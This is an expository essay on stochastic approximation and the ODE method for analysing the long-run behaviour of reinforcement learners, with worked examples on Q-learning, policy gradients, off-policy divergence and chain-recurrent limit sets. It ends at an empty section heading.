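# Stochastic approximation theory and the long-run behavior of reinforcement learners

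## Reinforcement learners as noisy update rules

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts itself so that actions with good scores become more likely. Engineers have applied it to games, robots, power systems and online shops. More recently, it has become a standard part of training language models, and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a cornerstone of fine-tuning and aligning them.

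Each adjustment a reinforcement learner makes is small and based on a handful of random observations, so it is partly right and partly noise. Stochastic approximation is the branch of mathematics that studies such processes. Its central idea is that the noise largely averages out over many small steps, and the learner drifts along a path described by an ordinary differential equation (ODE), which gives the direction and speed of motion at every point. Where this holds, researchers can study the equation to learn how training can end, instead of running the training repeatedly.

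### States, actions and values

The usual model of the learner's situation is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state s. The learner takes an action a and receives a reward r(s, a), and the environment moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). A policy π is the learner's rule for acting: π(a | s) is the probability of choosing a in state s. Later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the learner's aim is to maximize the expected value of

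r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Chen and colleagues call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon because it determines how far ahead rewards still matter. For γ = 0.9, it is ten steps.

The Q-function of a policy assigns to each pair (s, a) the expected discounted sum from taking a in s and following the policy afterwards. The best attainable Q-function, Q⋆, solves the Bellman optimality equation

Q⋆(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q⋆(s′, a′),

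where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) uses a two-state example throughout, in which an engine is either good or worn. Keeping a good engine gives a reward of 1, and the engine wears out with probability 0.5. Keeping a worn engine gives a reward of 0.2 and leaves it worn. Replacing either one gives a reward of −0.5 and puts a good engine in its place. With γ = 0.9, the best policy keeps a good engine and replaces a worn one. Q⋆ is 5.34 for keeping a good engine, 4.31 for replacing a worn one and 4.08 for keeping a worn one. The last value is the immediate reward of 0.2 plus 0.9 times 4.31, the value of replacing the engine at the next step.

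### Choosing and learning

A learner that holds estimates of Q still needs a rule for turning them into actions, and the rule has to leave some room for actions that currently look worse. Epsilon-greedy choice takes the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε and a uniformly random action with probability ε. Softmax choice spreads the probability according to the estimates:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/τ),

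where the sum runs over all actions b, and the temperature τ sets how much small differences matter. Take the worn engine, where replacing beats keeping by only 0.23. Epsilon-greedy choice with ε = 0.1 replaces it 95% of the time, and would do so however narrow the lead. Softmax choice replaces it 56% of the time at τ = 1 and 91% of the time at τ = 0.1. If the two estimates cross, the epsilon-greedy probability jumps from 95% to 5%, while the softmax probability slides through one half.

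Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is a way to learn the estimates without knowing P. After each move from s to s′ the learner updates one entry of its table:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)).

The number α is the step size. Suppose every entry starts at zero and α = 0.1. The learner keeps a good engine, receives a reward of 1 and finds the engine worn, so the entry for keeping a good engine rises to 0.1. It then replaces the worn engine. The reward is −0.5 and the best entry in the new state is 0.1, so the target is −0.5 + 0.09 = −0.41 and the entry for replacing falls to −0.041. The table now wrongly ranks keeping a worn engine, whose entry is still zero, above replacing it. A learner that always took the top-ranked action would never try replacing again, because keeping a worn engine always gives a small positive reward and so its entry would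 stay above the entry for replacing.

Policy gradient methods skip the table and adjust the policy itself. Let θ be the policy's parameters and J(θ) the expected total reward of an episode, taken here without discounting. Ronald Williams showed in 1992 that

∇J(θ) = E( Σ G ∇ log π(a | s; θ) ),

where the sum runs over the steps of an episode and G is the total reward from that step on. The learner plays an episode, computes the sum, and moves θ by α times the result. It needs no model of the environment to do this.

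The simplest case has one state and two actions. Action A gives a reward of 1, action B gives a reward of 0, and the learner picks A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). When it picks A, θ rises by α(1 − p). When it picks B, θ does not change because the reward is zero. The average change in θ per step is therefore αp(1 − p).

### The common form

Both methods are instances of one recursion, which the 2025 course notes *Stochastic approximation* write as

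θₙ₊₁ = θₙ + αₙ (f(θₙ) + ξₙ₊₁).

Here θ is whatever the learner adjusts, and αₙ is the step size at update n. The function f is the mean field, the average direction of the update at a given parameter value. The noise ξ is the deviation from that average, and its mean is zero given everything that has happened so far. The learner receives only the sum of f and ξ.

For the policy gradient, the mean field f is ∇J(θ), and the noise is the difference between one episode's sum and its expectation. In the two-action case, f = p(1 − p).

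In Q-learning, the parameter is the whole table of estimates Q. FQ denotes the right-hand side of the Bellman equation with Q in place of Q⋆. Rawat shows that the sampled target r + γ max Q(s′, a′) equals (FQ)(s, a) plus mean-zero noise, because s′ comes from the true distribution P. So an updated entry moves, on average, in the direction FQ − Q. Chen and colleagues analyze a synchronous version that updates every entry at every step, so its mean field is simply FQ − Q. If a learner updates only the state-action pair it has just visited, the mean field also weights each entry by how often the learner visits that pair, which depends on its policy.

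The mean field vanishes where Q = FQ. Applying F to any two tables shrinks the largest gap between them to at most γ times its original size, so only one table, Q⋆, can satisfy that equation. The policy gradient has no comparable guarantee, because its mean field vanishes wherever the gradient of J is zero, which can happen at a poor policy as well as at the best one.

### Estimating a mean reward

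The simplest recursion of this kind estimates the average reward of a single action. The textbook chapter *Model-Free Methods* also begins from this problem. Let m be the estimate and use step size 1/n:

mₙ = mₙ₋₁ + (1/n)(rₙ − mₙ₋₁).

Suppose the true mean is 6, which the learner does not know, and the first five rewards are 4, 10, 1, 7 and 8.

| n | Reward | Old estimate | Mean field (6 − old estimate) | Noise (reward − 6) | New estimate |
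|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | −1 | −5 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 8 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 6 |

Each new estimate is the average of the rewards so far. It reaches 6 after five updates by luck, and a sixth reward of 0 would pull it back to 5. In four of the five updates the noise is about as large as the mean field or larger, so a single update is poor evidence of where the process is heading. But the noise is zero on average, and the mean field always points towards 6.

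Dropping the noise and letting the steps become very small suggests the ODE

dm/dt = 6 − m, with solution m(t) = 6 + (m(0) − 6)e^(−t).

Time t here advances by the step size at each update, so with steps of 1/n, t is roughly the logarithm of the number of updates. Between update 10 and update 1,000, t increases by about 4.6, and the ODE shrinks the error at update 10 by a factor of e^(−4.6), or about 1/100. This matches the running average, where the first ten rewards carry a weight of 10/1,000 after 1,000 rewards. A general theorem makes this match precise for a wide class of learners.

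### How fast the steps may shrink

The recursion goes back to two statisticians at the University of North Carolina. Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, wanted to find the level of a stimulus at which a given share of subjects respond, when each trial reveals only whether one subject responded. Their rule lowers the level a little after a response and raises it a little after a non-response. They proved that the expected squared error goes to zero if, along with conditions on the responses, the step sizes satisfy

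α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … = ∞ and α₁² + α₂² + α₃² + … < ∞.

The plain sum of the step sizes must be infinite so that the learner can move as far as it needs to. Steps of 1/n² violate this condition because they add up to only about 1.64. With these steps in the mean-estimation example, the weight of the first reward in the estimate would never fall below one half, however many rewards followed.

The condition on the squared step sizes limits the noise. If each noise term has variance σ², the updates add noise with a total variance of about σ² times the sum of the squared step sizes. When that sum is finite, the variance of the remaining noise goes to zero as training continues. With a constant step size, the remaining variance does not shrink, and the estimate keeps fluctuating around its target. Step sizes of 1/n meet both conditions.

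Neither condition determines how long convergence takes, which in practice can matter more than whether it happens. Rawat tested a relative of Q-learning that estimates the value of a fixed policy, using the best policy for the engine problem. The true values are 5.34 and 4.31. Each schedule ran for 20,000 steps on each of 20 random seeds, and n is the number of visits to the state in question.

| Step size | Sum of steps | Sum of squared steps | Final error |
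|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 0.05 | 1,000 | 50 | 0.17 |
| 1/n | 19.5 | 3.29 | 1.71 |
| 1/n^0.7 | 98.8 | 6.08 | 0.045 |
| 1/n² | 3.3 | 2.16 | 4.03 |

The schedule 1/n satisfies both conditions but finishes ten times further from the truth than the constant step, which fails one. The ODE clock explains most of this gap. The steps are split between two states, so each state's clock reads about half the sum in the table. The slowest part of the error in this problem decays like e^(−0.1t), because 1 − γ = 0.1. That leaves about 85% of the starting error under 1/n², 38% under 1/n and less than 1% under 1/n^0.7. With a starting error of around 5, these percentages give errors close to those Rawat measured. For the constant step, the clock reads 500 and the starting error has become negligible, so the remaining error is jitter.

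### What training restores and what it passes through

The end state of training matters for safety because a test examines a learner at one moment. The same test result can come from a learner whose parameters have settled at a value that the updates restore after a disturbance, or from one whose parameters are only passing through that value.

The two-action policy gradient shows how hard these are to tell apart from behavior alone. If it starts at p = 0.01, it picks the worse action 99% of the time. The ODE takes about 108 units of clock time to reach p = 0.5, and p stays below 10% for the first 95. With a fixed step size of 0.01, those 95 units are about 9,500 updates, during which a tester would see a learner that nearly always picks the worse action and hardly changes. But the mean field p(1 − p) is positive everywhere, so the habit disappears if training goes on long enough.

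A mean field of zero at a point also doesn't guarantee that the process will return there after a disturbance. *Stochastic approximation* describes an urn that gains one ball at a time, where the chance that the next ball is red depends on the fraction already red. Suppose each step draws three balls with replacement and adds a ball of the majority color. When exactly half the balls are red, the mean field is zero. At 60% red, the next ball is red with probability 65%, so the excess tends to grow, and the urn ends up almost entirely one color.

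If training restores a harmful behavior, more of the same training will undo a one-off correction, and the lasting fix is to change the reward or the environment. If training merely passes through a good behavior, a reassuring test result will go out of date as training continues. A developer can stop training and freeze the parameters, which preserves the current behavior whether or not training would restore it. But this works only until someone resumes training, which developers often do.

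Watching a training run level off is a poor substitute for knowing where it can settle. Rawat warns that reinforcement learning algorithms can converge to suboptimal policies without any sign of it, and that guarantees of global convergence are missing outside the tabular case. Q-learning with a finite table in a fixed environment has a single possible end state, which anyone can calculate beforehand from the rewards and transition probabilities. Most learners that people care about are not like this, which raises the question of which behaviors can persist under their training and whether anyone can know them in advance.

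## How a noisy learner comes to follow a differential equation

An ODE can predict a learner's future only if the learner's noisy path stays close to the ODE's solutions. In 1977, the control theorist Lennart Ljung introduced the argument that it does, and Harold Kushner and Dean Clark developed the argument in a book the following year. The idea is to compare the path with a solution of the ODE over a stretch of training long enough for the noise to cancel but short enough that small errors don't build up.

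### Putting the learner on the ODE's clock

We can treat update n of the recursion θₙ₊₁ = θₙ + αₙ(f(θₙ) + ξₙ₊₁) as lasting for a time αₙ. Plotting each θₙ against the time at which it occurs, and joining neighboring points with straight lines, gives a continuous path X(t) whose slope during update n is f(θₙ) + ξₙ₊₁. Without the noise, the recursion would be Euler's method, the simplest way to solve an ODE on a computer. *The ODE Method for Asymptotic Statistics in Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* (Borkar, Chen and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats the learner as a noisy Euler approximation.

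Now start a fresh ODE solution from the learner's position at update n, and follow both until update m. The learner's position is then

θₘ = θₙ + Σ αᵢ f(θᵢ) + Σ αᵢ ξᵢ₊₁,

where both sums run from i = n to m − 1. The first sum is close to the integral of f along the path, and the ODE solution accumulates an integral of the same kind. The second sum is the noise over the window, and the proof depends on its size.

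With steps of 1/n, time grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of updates, so a window of length 1 that opens at update 100 closes near update 272. If each noise term has variance σ² and a mean of zero given the past, the total noise over this window has a standard deviation of about 0.08σ. A window of the same length that opens at update 10,000 contains about 17,000 updates, and the standard deviation falls to about 0.008σ. The individual noise terms are no smaller, but there are more of them, each with a smaller weight, so they cancel better. The drift does not fade in the same way, because the step sizes in the window still add up to 1.

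Once noise pushes the path off the ODE solution, f takes a different value there, which can widen the gap further. The proof limits this growth by requiring f to be Lipschitz, meaning that |f(x) − f(y)| is at most L|x − y| for some constant L and all x and y. By Grönwall's inequality, the gap at any moment in a window of length T is then at most e^(LT) times the accumulated noise and rounding error. For L = 1, this factor is 2.7 when T = 1 and about 22,000 when T = 10. These are worst cases. In the mean-estimation example, solutions of the ODE move closer together, so the gap shrinks. In general, though, the path may not follow the ODE closely over long windows until much later in training than it does over short ones.

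For any fixed T the factor e^(LT) is a constant while the noise goes to zero, so the mismatch goes to zero too. Benaïm and Hirsch (1996), in *Asymptotic pseudotrajectories and chain recurrent flows, with applications*, turned this property into a definition. Let Φₕ(x) be the point that the ODE reaches after time h from x. The path X is an asymptotic pseudotrajectory of the ODE if, for every T > 0,

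max |X(t + h) − Φₕ(X(t))| → 0 as t → ∞,

where the maximum runs over h from 0 to T.

The comparison restarts at every t, so the definition does not require the path to stay near one ODE solution forever. For example, every solution of the ODE dx/dt = 0 is constant. The path X(t) = sin(ln(1 + t)) is an asymptotic pseudotrajectory of this ODE because its movement over any time window of fixed length shrinks to zero as t grows. But the path keeps swinging between −1 and 1, so it never settles near one constant solution.

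This slack doesn't matter when a single rest point attracts every solution. Solutions that start anywhere in a bounded region come close to that point within some fixed time, and late in training the learner follows them there and stays. Benaïm and Hirsch credit Kushner and Clark with the local version, in which a path that keeps returning to the basin of a stable rest point converges to that point. If the ODE has several rest points, or cycles, identifying the possible end states requires a closer study of limit sets.

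### What can break the match

A mean field can fail to be Lipschitz in several ways. It may jump, as it can when a learner switches abruptly between actions. It may be infinitely steep somewhere, and then the ODE can have more than one solution from the same start. For example, if dx/dt = √|x| and x starts at zero, x can stay there forever or leave at any moment. The mean field may also grow too fast. With f(θ) = −θ³, every ODE solution goes to zero, but a learner at θ = 10 with a step size of 0.1 jumps to −90. The next step size, 1/11, takes it to about 66,000, and the step sizes shrink far too slowly to stop it from diverging.

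The noise must have mean zero given the past, because any predictable part of it belongs to the mean field. It also must not produce extreme values too often. Robbins and Monro's condition on the squared step sizes suits noise with finite variance. *Almost Sure Convergence of Nonlinear Stochastic Approximation* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition for other noise, in recursions with one rest point and a mean field that pulls steadily towards it. If the noise has a finite p-th moment, meaning that the expected value of |ξ|^p is finite, then the sum of αₙ^p must be finite instead of the sum of αₙ². For steps of 1/n^c, this allows any c above 1/p, up to 1.

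With steps of 1/n^c, c must be above 2/3 if the noise has infinite variance but a finite moment of order 1.5. Bounded noise has finite moments of every order, so the learner converges even with steps of 1/n^0.3, although the squares of these steps have an infinite sum, which the classical condition rules out.

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that the threshold is tight for steps of this form. To see why, suppose the noise at update n is n^c or −n^c, each with probability n^(−cp)/2, and zero otherwise. Its p-th moment is 1. Each time the noise is nonzero, it moves the parameter by n^(−c) · n^c = 1. If cp is at most 1, the probabilities of these jumps sum to infinity, so independent draws produce them forever and the parameter never settles.

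### A test for runaway parameters

The proof also needs the parameters to stay bounded, and this is often the hardest condition to check. *Convergence of stochastic gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (2026) remarks that the difficulty leads most earlier work simply to assume it. Borkar and Meyn (2000), in *The O.D.E. Method for Convergence of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to derive it from a second, simpler ODE. Its mean field is

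f∞(θ) = lim f(rθ)/r as r → ∞,

which shows how f looks from so far away that only the terms growing in proportion to θ still count. For mean estimation, f(m) = 6 − m and f∞(m) = −m.

Their theorem assumes that f is Lipschitz, that this limit exists, and that the step sizes meet the Robbins–Monro conditions. The noise must have mean zero given the past, and its variance may grow with the parameters up to a constant times 1 + |θ|². If zero is an asymptotically stable rest point of dθ/dt = f∞(θ), often called the ODE at infinity, the parameters stay bounded with probability one.

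The proof uses the windows again. If a window starts with the parameters at a large distance r from zero, dividing the whole path by r gives a scaled path that starts at distance 1. Its mean field is nearly f∞ and its noise still has bounded variance, so late in training it tracks the ODE at infinity. Since that ODE leads to zero, a long enough window brings its solution within distance 1/4 of zero. The scaled path follows the solution closely enough to end within 1/2, so the learner has at least halved its distance from zero. Because this happens whenever the parameters are too far from zero, they cannot diverge to infinity.

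The theorem does not specify the bound's value, which can differ from run to run. It does not cover f(θ) = −θ³, because f(rθ)/r = −r²θ³ has no finite limit.

### Q-learning with a table

Tabular Q-learning passes the test for any rewards. When the learner updates every entry at each step, its ODE is dQ/dt = FQ − Q, where FQ is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. If the entry furthest from its correct value in Q⋆ is too high by g, then FQ exceeds Q⋆ at that entry by at most γg, because F shrinks the largest gap between two tables to at most γ times its size. The entry therefore moves at a rate of at most γg − g = −(1 − γ)g. The same argument with the signs reversed covers an entry that is too low, so the largest error falls at least as fast as e^(−(1−γ)t).

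The ODE at infinity is the ODE for the same problem with all rewards set to zero. This is again a contraction, with the zero table as its only rest point, so the estimates stay bounded. Borkar and Meyn conclude that the estimates converge to Q⋆ from any starting table, but this result does not establish how fast they converge. In the engine problem, with γ = 0.9, reducing the slowest-decaying part of the error by a factor of 100 takes about 46 units of clock time, or about 10²⁰ updates of every entry with steps of 1/n.

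Lee and Na, in *A Smooth Polynomial Lyapunov Certificate for Convergence of Q-Learning*, show that the ODE still converges exponentially to Q⋆ when the learner updates one entry at a time, as long as it updates every entry with a positive long-run frequency. The largest error is awkward to differentiate because the entry that holds it can change, so Lee and Na instead track a weighted sum of the errors raised to a high even power. The sixteenth power is enough for the engine problem, which has four entries.

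If one frequency is zero, that entry stays fixed and the others adjust to it. For example, if the engine learner never tries replacing a worn engine again, its entry for replacing stays at −0.041. The table still converges, but its entry for keeping a worn engine converges to 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, the value of keeping a worn engine forever, instead of the correct value of 4.08.

Lee and Na also examine a variant whose update target uses a softmax-weighted average of the next estimates instead of their maximum. The resulting operator may not be a contraction, and they prove only that the ODE's solution ends up in a region around Q⋆. For the engine problem with a temperature of 0.1 and equal update frequencies, their formula gives this region a radius of about 0.62. Replacing a worn engine is better than keeping it by only 0.23, so the guarantee is too loose to determine which action ends up with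 the higher estimate.

### When the average update points outward

Large problems have too many states for a table. A common substitute is to describe each state s by a few numbers, called features, and estimate its value as a weighted sum of them. The learner adjusts the weights by temporal-difference learning, which moves the estimate for a state towards the reward plus γ times the estimate for the next state. Learning is off-policy if the data come from a different policy than the one whose value the learner is estimating.

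A problem with two states and one weight w is enough to show what can go wrong. State 1 has the feature x = 1 and state 2 has x = 2, so the estimated values are w and 2w. Every reward is zero. The correct values are therefore zero too, and w = 0 represents them exactly. The policy under evaluation always moves to state 2, while the policy that collects the data moves to either state with probability 1/2. With γ = 0.9, the update is

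w ← w + αρ(0.9 · w x(s′) − w x(s)) x(s).

The factor ρ corrects for the difference between the policies. It equals the chosen action's probability under the first policy divided by its probability under the second, so it is 2 for a move to state 2 and 0 for a move to state 1.

| Move | Probability | Change in w |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 to state 2 | 1/4 | +1.6αw |
| State 2 to state 2 | 1/4 | −0.8αw |
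| Either state to state 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

The average change per update is 0.2αw, so the ODE is dw/dt = 0.2w. Starting from w = 1, the weight reaches 7.4 at t = 10 and about 490 million at t = 100, which is 10,000 updates at a step size of α = 0.01. The mean field itself drives the weight to infinity, even without noise.

The trouble comes from the shared weight. In state 1 the estimate is w and its target is 1.8w, so the learner raises w, which raises the target by even more. Updates in state 2 correct this by lowering w, because the estimate there is 2w and its target is 1.8w. If the data came from the policy being evaluated, the learner would spend all its time in state 2, and its ODE would be dw/dt = −0.4w, which is stable. If the data policy instead moves to state 1 with probability d, the coefficient is 1.2d − 0.4, and the weight diverges once d exceeds one third.

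This learner fails Borkar and Meyn's test, because its ODE at infinity is also dw/dt = 0.2w. Smaller steps slow the growth but don't stop it. With steps of 1/n, the weight grows roughly like n^0.2, so it quadruples over the first thousand updates and quadruples again by update 1,000,000. On an ordinary plot, this could look like leveling off. Different rewards would move the rest point but leave the coefficient at 0.2, so the weight would grow away from the new point instead. If the programmer capped w at 10, a learner that started at w = 1 would end up at the cap, which has nothing to do with the true values. Giving each state its own weight does work, because it makes the problem tabular again.

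With several weights, the mean field has the form Aw + b for some matrix A. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise*, point out that stability requires only that every eigenvalue of A have a negative real part. Several earlier results required A to be negative definite, a stronger condition. Liu and colleagues give a reinforcement learning algorithm that meets only the weaker one.

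### Data that arrive in sequence

So far the noise has had mean zero given the past. This condition usually fails when a learner moves through an environment, because its next observation depends on its current state. The data then form a Markov chain, and successive errors are correlated.

Suppose a learner keeps an estimate m of the mean of a reward that is always 0 or 12 and switches between the two with probability 0.01 at each step. The mean is 6, but after a reward of 12, the expected noise in the next reward is 5.88. Runs of equal rewards last about 100 steps, and over a long window the total noise has about 99 times the variance that independent rewards would give. The ODE is still dm/dt = 6 − m, but with step sizes of 1/n the learner needs about 99 times as many updates to follow it equally closely.

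Borkar and colleagues use a standard device, Poisson's equation, to bring such noise back to the familiar kind. Let g be the total future excess over the mean, counting the current reward. After a reward of 12 the expected excesses are 6, 5.88 and so on, which add up to g = 300. After a reward of 0, g = −300. The current noise then equals

(g(next) − expected g(next)) + (g(now) − g(next)).

The first bracket has mean zero given the past. After a reward of 12, it is 6 with probability 0.99 and −594 with probability 0.01. When the learner adds up its updates, neighboring terms in the second bracket nearly cancel, leaving the terms at the two ends of the window and some small corrections, all of which vanish as the step size shrinks.

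The method gives weaker guarantees if the chain has infinitely many states. Borkar and colleagues construct a learner with the mean field −θ whose data come from a single-server queue that can grow to any length. The parameter converges to zero with probability one, but when the queue's load exceeds one half, the expected value of θ² goes to infinity. Over time, large deviations from zero become rarer but also larger, so convergence with probability one does not guarantee that the mean squared error is small, or even finite, in the limit.

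The original Borkar–Meyn theorem does not cover Markov data. Liu and colleagues extend it to such data and explain why earlier extensions did not cover important learners. One earlier extension, by Ramaswamy and Bhatnagar in 2018, requires stability under the worst possible sequence of data. In the two-state example, if the data policy moves to state 1 only 20% of the time, the average coefficient is −0.16 and the mean field is stable. The example still fails the 2018 condition, because an endless sequence of moves from state 1 to state 2 would send the weight to infinity. Liu and colleagues require the ODE at infinity to be stable only for the average update.

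In exchange, they require long-run averages of the data to converge quickly enough for the chosen step sizes. Steps of 1/n need only the ordinary law of large numbers, which holds for any finite Markov chain that can get from every state to every other. Steps that shrink more slowly need a sharper law. Their main application is off-policy learning with eligibility traces, which are running records of recent features that let one reward update many earlier estimates. In off-policy learning, these records can grow without bound even when the environment has only a few states. The ordinary law holds for them, but it is not yet known whether the sharper law does.

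### Data with a longer memory

Sometimes even the current state leaves out relevant information, for instance because the learner sees only some features of it. *Stochastic approximation in non-markovian environments revisited* (Borkar, 2026) builds on Borkar's earlier result that a learner with stationary data of this kind behaves as if its data came from a Markov chain, apart from an error that vanishes over time. This chain, which he calls a Markov mimic, has the same distribution of consecutive pairs as the real data.

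The new paper deals with data whose long-run averages differ from one run to another. Suppose a coin toss at the start of each run sets the mean reward to either 4 or 8 forever. Each learner follows dm/dt = 4 − m or dm/dt = 8 − m. No learner follows dm/dt = 6 − m, although 6 is the average over all runs. In such cases, the distant past determines which ODE the learner tracks.

Borkar suggests that this could help explain long-term memory in continual learning and in transformers, the neural networks behind language models, which use attention to draw on a long stretch of earlier input. He offers this as an intuition and proves no result about a particular network. But the coin-toss case shows that the update rule and the average reward alone may not be enough to forecast a learner's behavior, because two identical learners can follow different equations from the first step.

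## Limit sets and chain recurrence

Mathematically, a run ends at its limit set, the set of all points that the parameters never stop returning close to. For the mean-estimation learner, this is the single value 6. A learner whose parameters circle forever has a loop as its limit set, and larger sets are possible. Because the learner tracks the ODE only over windows of fixed length, its limit set may not be the limit set of any single solution of the ODE. In *A Dynamical System Approach to Stochastic Approximations*, Benaim (1996) worked out which sets can occur.

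### From rest points to chains

A rest point is a parameter value at which the mean field is zero, so a solution that starts there stays there. A periodic orbit is a loop that a solution travels around repeatedly, taking the same time on each lap, like the circles around the origin under dx/dt = −y, dy/dt = x. The mean field is nonzero everywhere on such a loop.

An invariant set contains the entire past and future of every solution that passes through it. Rest points and periodic orbits are invariant, but so are many sets that no learner could keep revisiting in full. In the two-action policy gradient, the probability p of the better action obeys dp/dt = p²(1 − p)². The interval from 0 to 1 is invariant because every solution inside it tends to 0 backward in time and to 1 forward in time. But the drift only raises p, so once the noise has become small, a learner cannot keep returning to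 both 0.1 and 0.9.

Chain recurrence extends the idea of periodicity by allowing small jumps between stretches of the ODE's flow. Given a jump size δ and a minimum travel time T, a chain from x to y starts within δ of x, follows the ODE for at least time T, makes a jump smaller than δ, and repeats these two steps until a jump lands on y. The point x is chain recurrent if there is such a chain from x back to x for every δ > 0 and T > 0. Benaim describes these as points that would seem periodic to an observer who knew positions only to a finite accuracy.

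Without the minimum time T, every point would be chain recurrent. In the mean-estimation ODE, dm/dt = 6 − m, a chain could start at 10, follow the ODE for 0.01 units to 9.96, and jump straight back. With T = 1 and δ = 0.1, the first leg and jump bring the chain below 7.7, and each later leg cuts the remaining distance to 6 by a factor of at least 2.7. Jumps of at most 0.1 are too small to return the chain to 10, so 10 is not chain recurrent. The only chain-recurrent point is 6.

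A chain that returns to x may pass through any part of the parameter space. Internal chain transitivity is stricter, and it is a property of a set instead of a point. A compact (closed and bounded) invariant set is internally chain transitive if chains lead from each of its points to every other while staying inside the set. Equivalently, the set contains no attractor smaller than itself, a description that *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) takes from *Dynamics of stochastic approximation algorithms* (Benaïm, 1999). Chains with small enough jumps could enter the neighborhood of a smaller attractor but never leave to reach the rest of the set.

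### The limit-set theorem

Benaim proved that, with probability one, the limit set of a bounded run is compact, connected, invariant and internally chain transitive. The theorem assumes that the mean field is continuous, that the ODE has exactly one solution from each starting point, and that the noise accumulated over any window of fixed length in ODE time goes to zero as training continues.

In the proof, the jumps come from the noise. We divide the late part of the learner's path into pieces that each last between T and 2T, and start a new ODE solution from the learner's position at the beginning of each piece. By the end of a piece, accumulated noise and rounding error have slightly separated the learner from the solution, so there is a jump of that size to the start of the next solution. These errors shrink toward zero, so for any chosen δ, every jump is eventually smaller than δ.

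If x and y are in the limit set, the learner comes back near each of them again and again. The pieces between two visits to x form a chain from x to x, and the pieces between a visit to x and a later visit to y form a chain from x to y. Late in the run, all the landing points are close to the limit set. Benaim moves them onto the set in his proof, so the chain stays inside it.

The limit set is connected because the learner's steps shrink to zero. If the learner kept visiting two separate regions, it would keep crossing the gap between them in tiny steps, so some points in the gap would also belong to the limit set.

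Benaim also proved a converse, that every connected, internally chain-recurrent set is the exact limit set of some run whose vanishing disturbances satisfy the theorem's conditions. Ruling out any of these sets therefore requires further assumptions about the noise or the step sizes. However, Benaim constructed the disturbances to fit each set, and random noise might never produce them.

If there are only two parameters and the rest points are isolated, every limit set is a connected union of rest points, periodic orbits and cycles of rest points. A cycle of rest points is a loop of solutions that lead from one rest point to the next. With three or more parameters, solutions of the ODE can also be chaotic. Some game theorists use chain-recurrent sets to describe the joint long-run behavior of several learners, although critics find these sets brittle.

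### Two flows on a circle

Pemantle illustrates the theorem with two flows on a circle that have the same two rest points, one at the top and one at the bottom. Let θ be the angle measured clockwise from the top. In the first flow, every other point moves clockwise, for instance with dθ/dt = sin²θ. The second flow is the same on the right half but reversed on the left, so points on both sides move down toward the bottom.

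In the first flow, small jumps are enough to carry a point all the way around the circle. Without a jump, a point that starts at the top stays there. A jump of 0.01 clockwise puts it on the right half, and after about 200 units of clock time it is within 0.01 of the bottom. A jump of 0.02 then carries it past the bottom, and after another 200 units it is almost back at the top. With jumps one tenth as large, the lap takes ten times as long, but still a finite time. Every point on the circle is therefore chain recurrent, although only two points are at rest and no solution completes a lap.

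In the second flow, the bottom is an attractor. Suppose a chain with T = 100 has come within 0.1 of the bottom. Each leg brings it to within about 0.009 of the bottom, so jumps smaller than 0.09 can never take it more than 0.1 away again. The top and the bottom are the only chain-recurrent points.

| Set | First flow | Second flow |
|---|---|---|
| Top alone | Candidate | Candidate |
| Bottom alone | Candidate | Candidate |
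| Top and bottom together | Excluded: not connected | Excluded: not connected |
| Right half with both rest points | Excluded: no way back inside the set | Excluded: trapped at the bottom |
| Whole circle | Candidate | Excluded: trapped at the bottom |

The right half shows why the word "internally" is needed. In the first flow, the right half is compact, connected and invariant, and all its points are chain recurrent. But a chain from the bottom back to the top has to go through the left half. A learner that kept returning to the top this way would also have limit points in the left half.

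Faure and Roth (2018) state in *Stochastic approximations of set-valued dynamical systems* that if an internally chain transitive set contains any point in the basin of an attractor, the whole set lies inside that attractor. In the second flow, the basin of the bottom is everything except the top, so a limit set that contains any point other than the top can only be the bottom.

### When something always decreases

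The second flow is easy to analyze because height decreases along every solution that is not at rest. A continuous function V with this property is a strict Lyapunov function. The first flow cannot have one, since V would have to decrease all the way around the circle and end up with a lower value at the same point where it started.

A strict Lyapunov function V usually leaves only rest points as candidates for the limit set. Away from the rest points, following the ODE for time T lowers V by at least some fixed amount. Small enough jumps raise V by less than this, so a chain that leaves any other point cannot return to it. Benaim concludes that if the rest points are also isolated, a bounded run converges to one of them.

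Policy gradient learning has a Lyapunov function, V = −J, because the expected reward J rises along its ODE at the rate |∇J|². Tabular Q-learning does not follow a gradient, but the largest error in its table always shrinks along its ODE, so that error is a Lyapunov function. Pemantle notes that early work on stochastic approximation concentrated on gradients and similarly simple cases. For learners in general, the existence of a Lyapunov function is a strong assumption, and analysis usually begins with looking for one.

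The result needs a further condition if the rest points are not isolated. Under dx/dt = 0 every point is a rest point, so V(x) = x is a strict Lyapunov function because there are no moving solutions along which it must decrease. But the path sin(ln(1 + t)) from the previous section has the whole interval from −1 to 1 as its limit set. Chains can move from one rest point to the next in small jumps, whether V rises or falls between them. Pemantle's version excludes this by requiring that the set of values V takes at the rest points contain no interval. The limit set then consists of rest points that all have the same value of V.

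The limit set may still contain more than one point. Suppose a learner predicts the number 1 by multiplying two weights, u and v, and follows the gradient of its squared error. Every point on the curve uv = 1 has zero error, so the Lyapunov function cannot be used to tell whether the learner settles at one point or keeps drifting along the curve.

### Average-reward Q-learning

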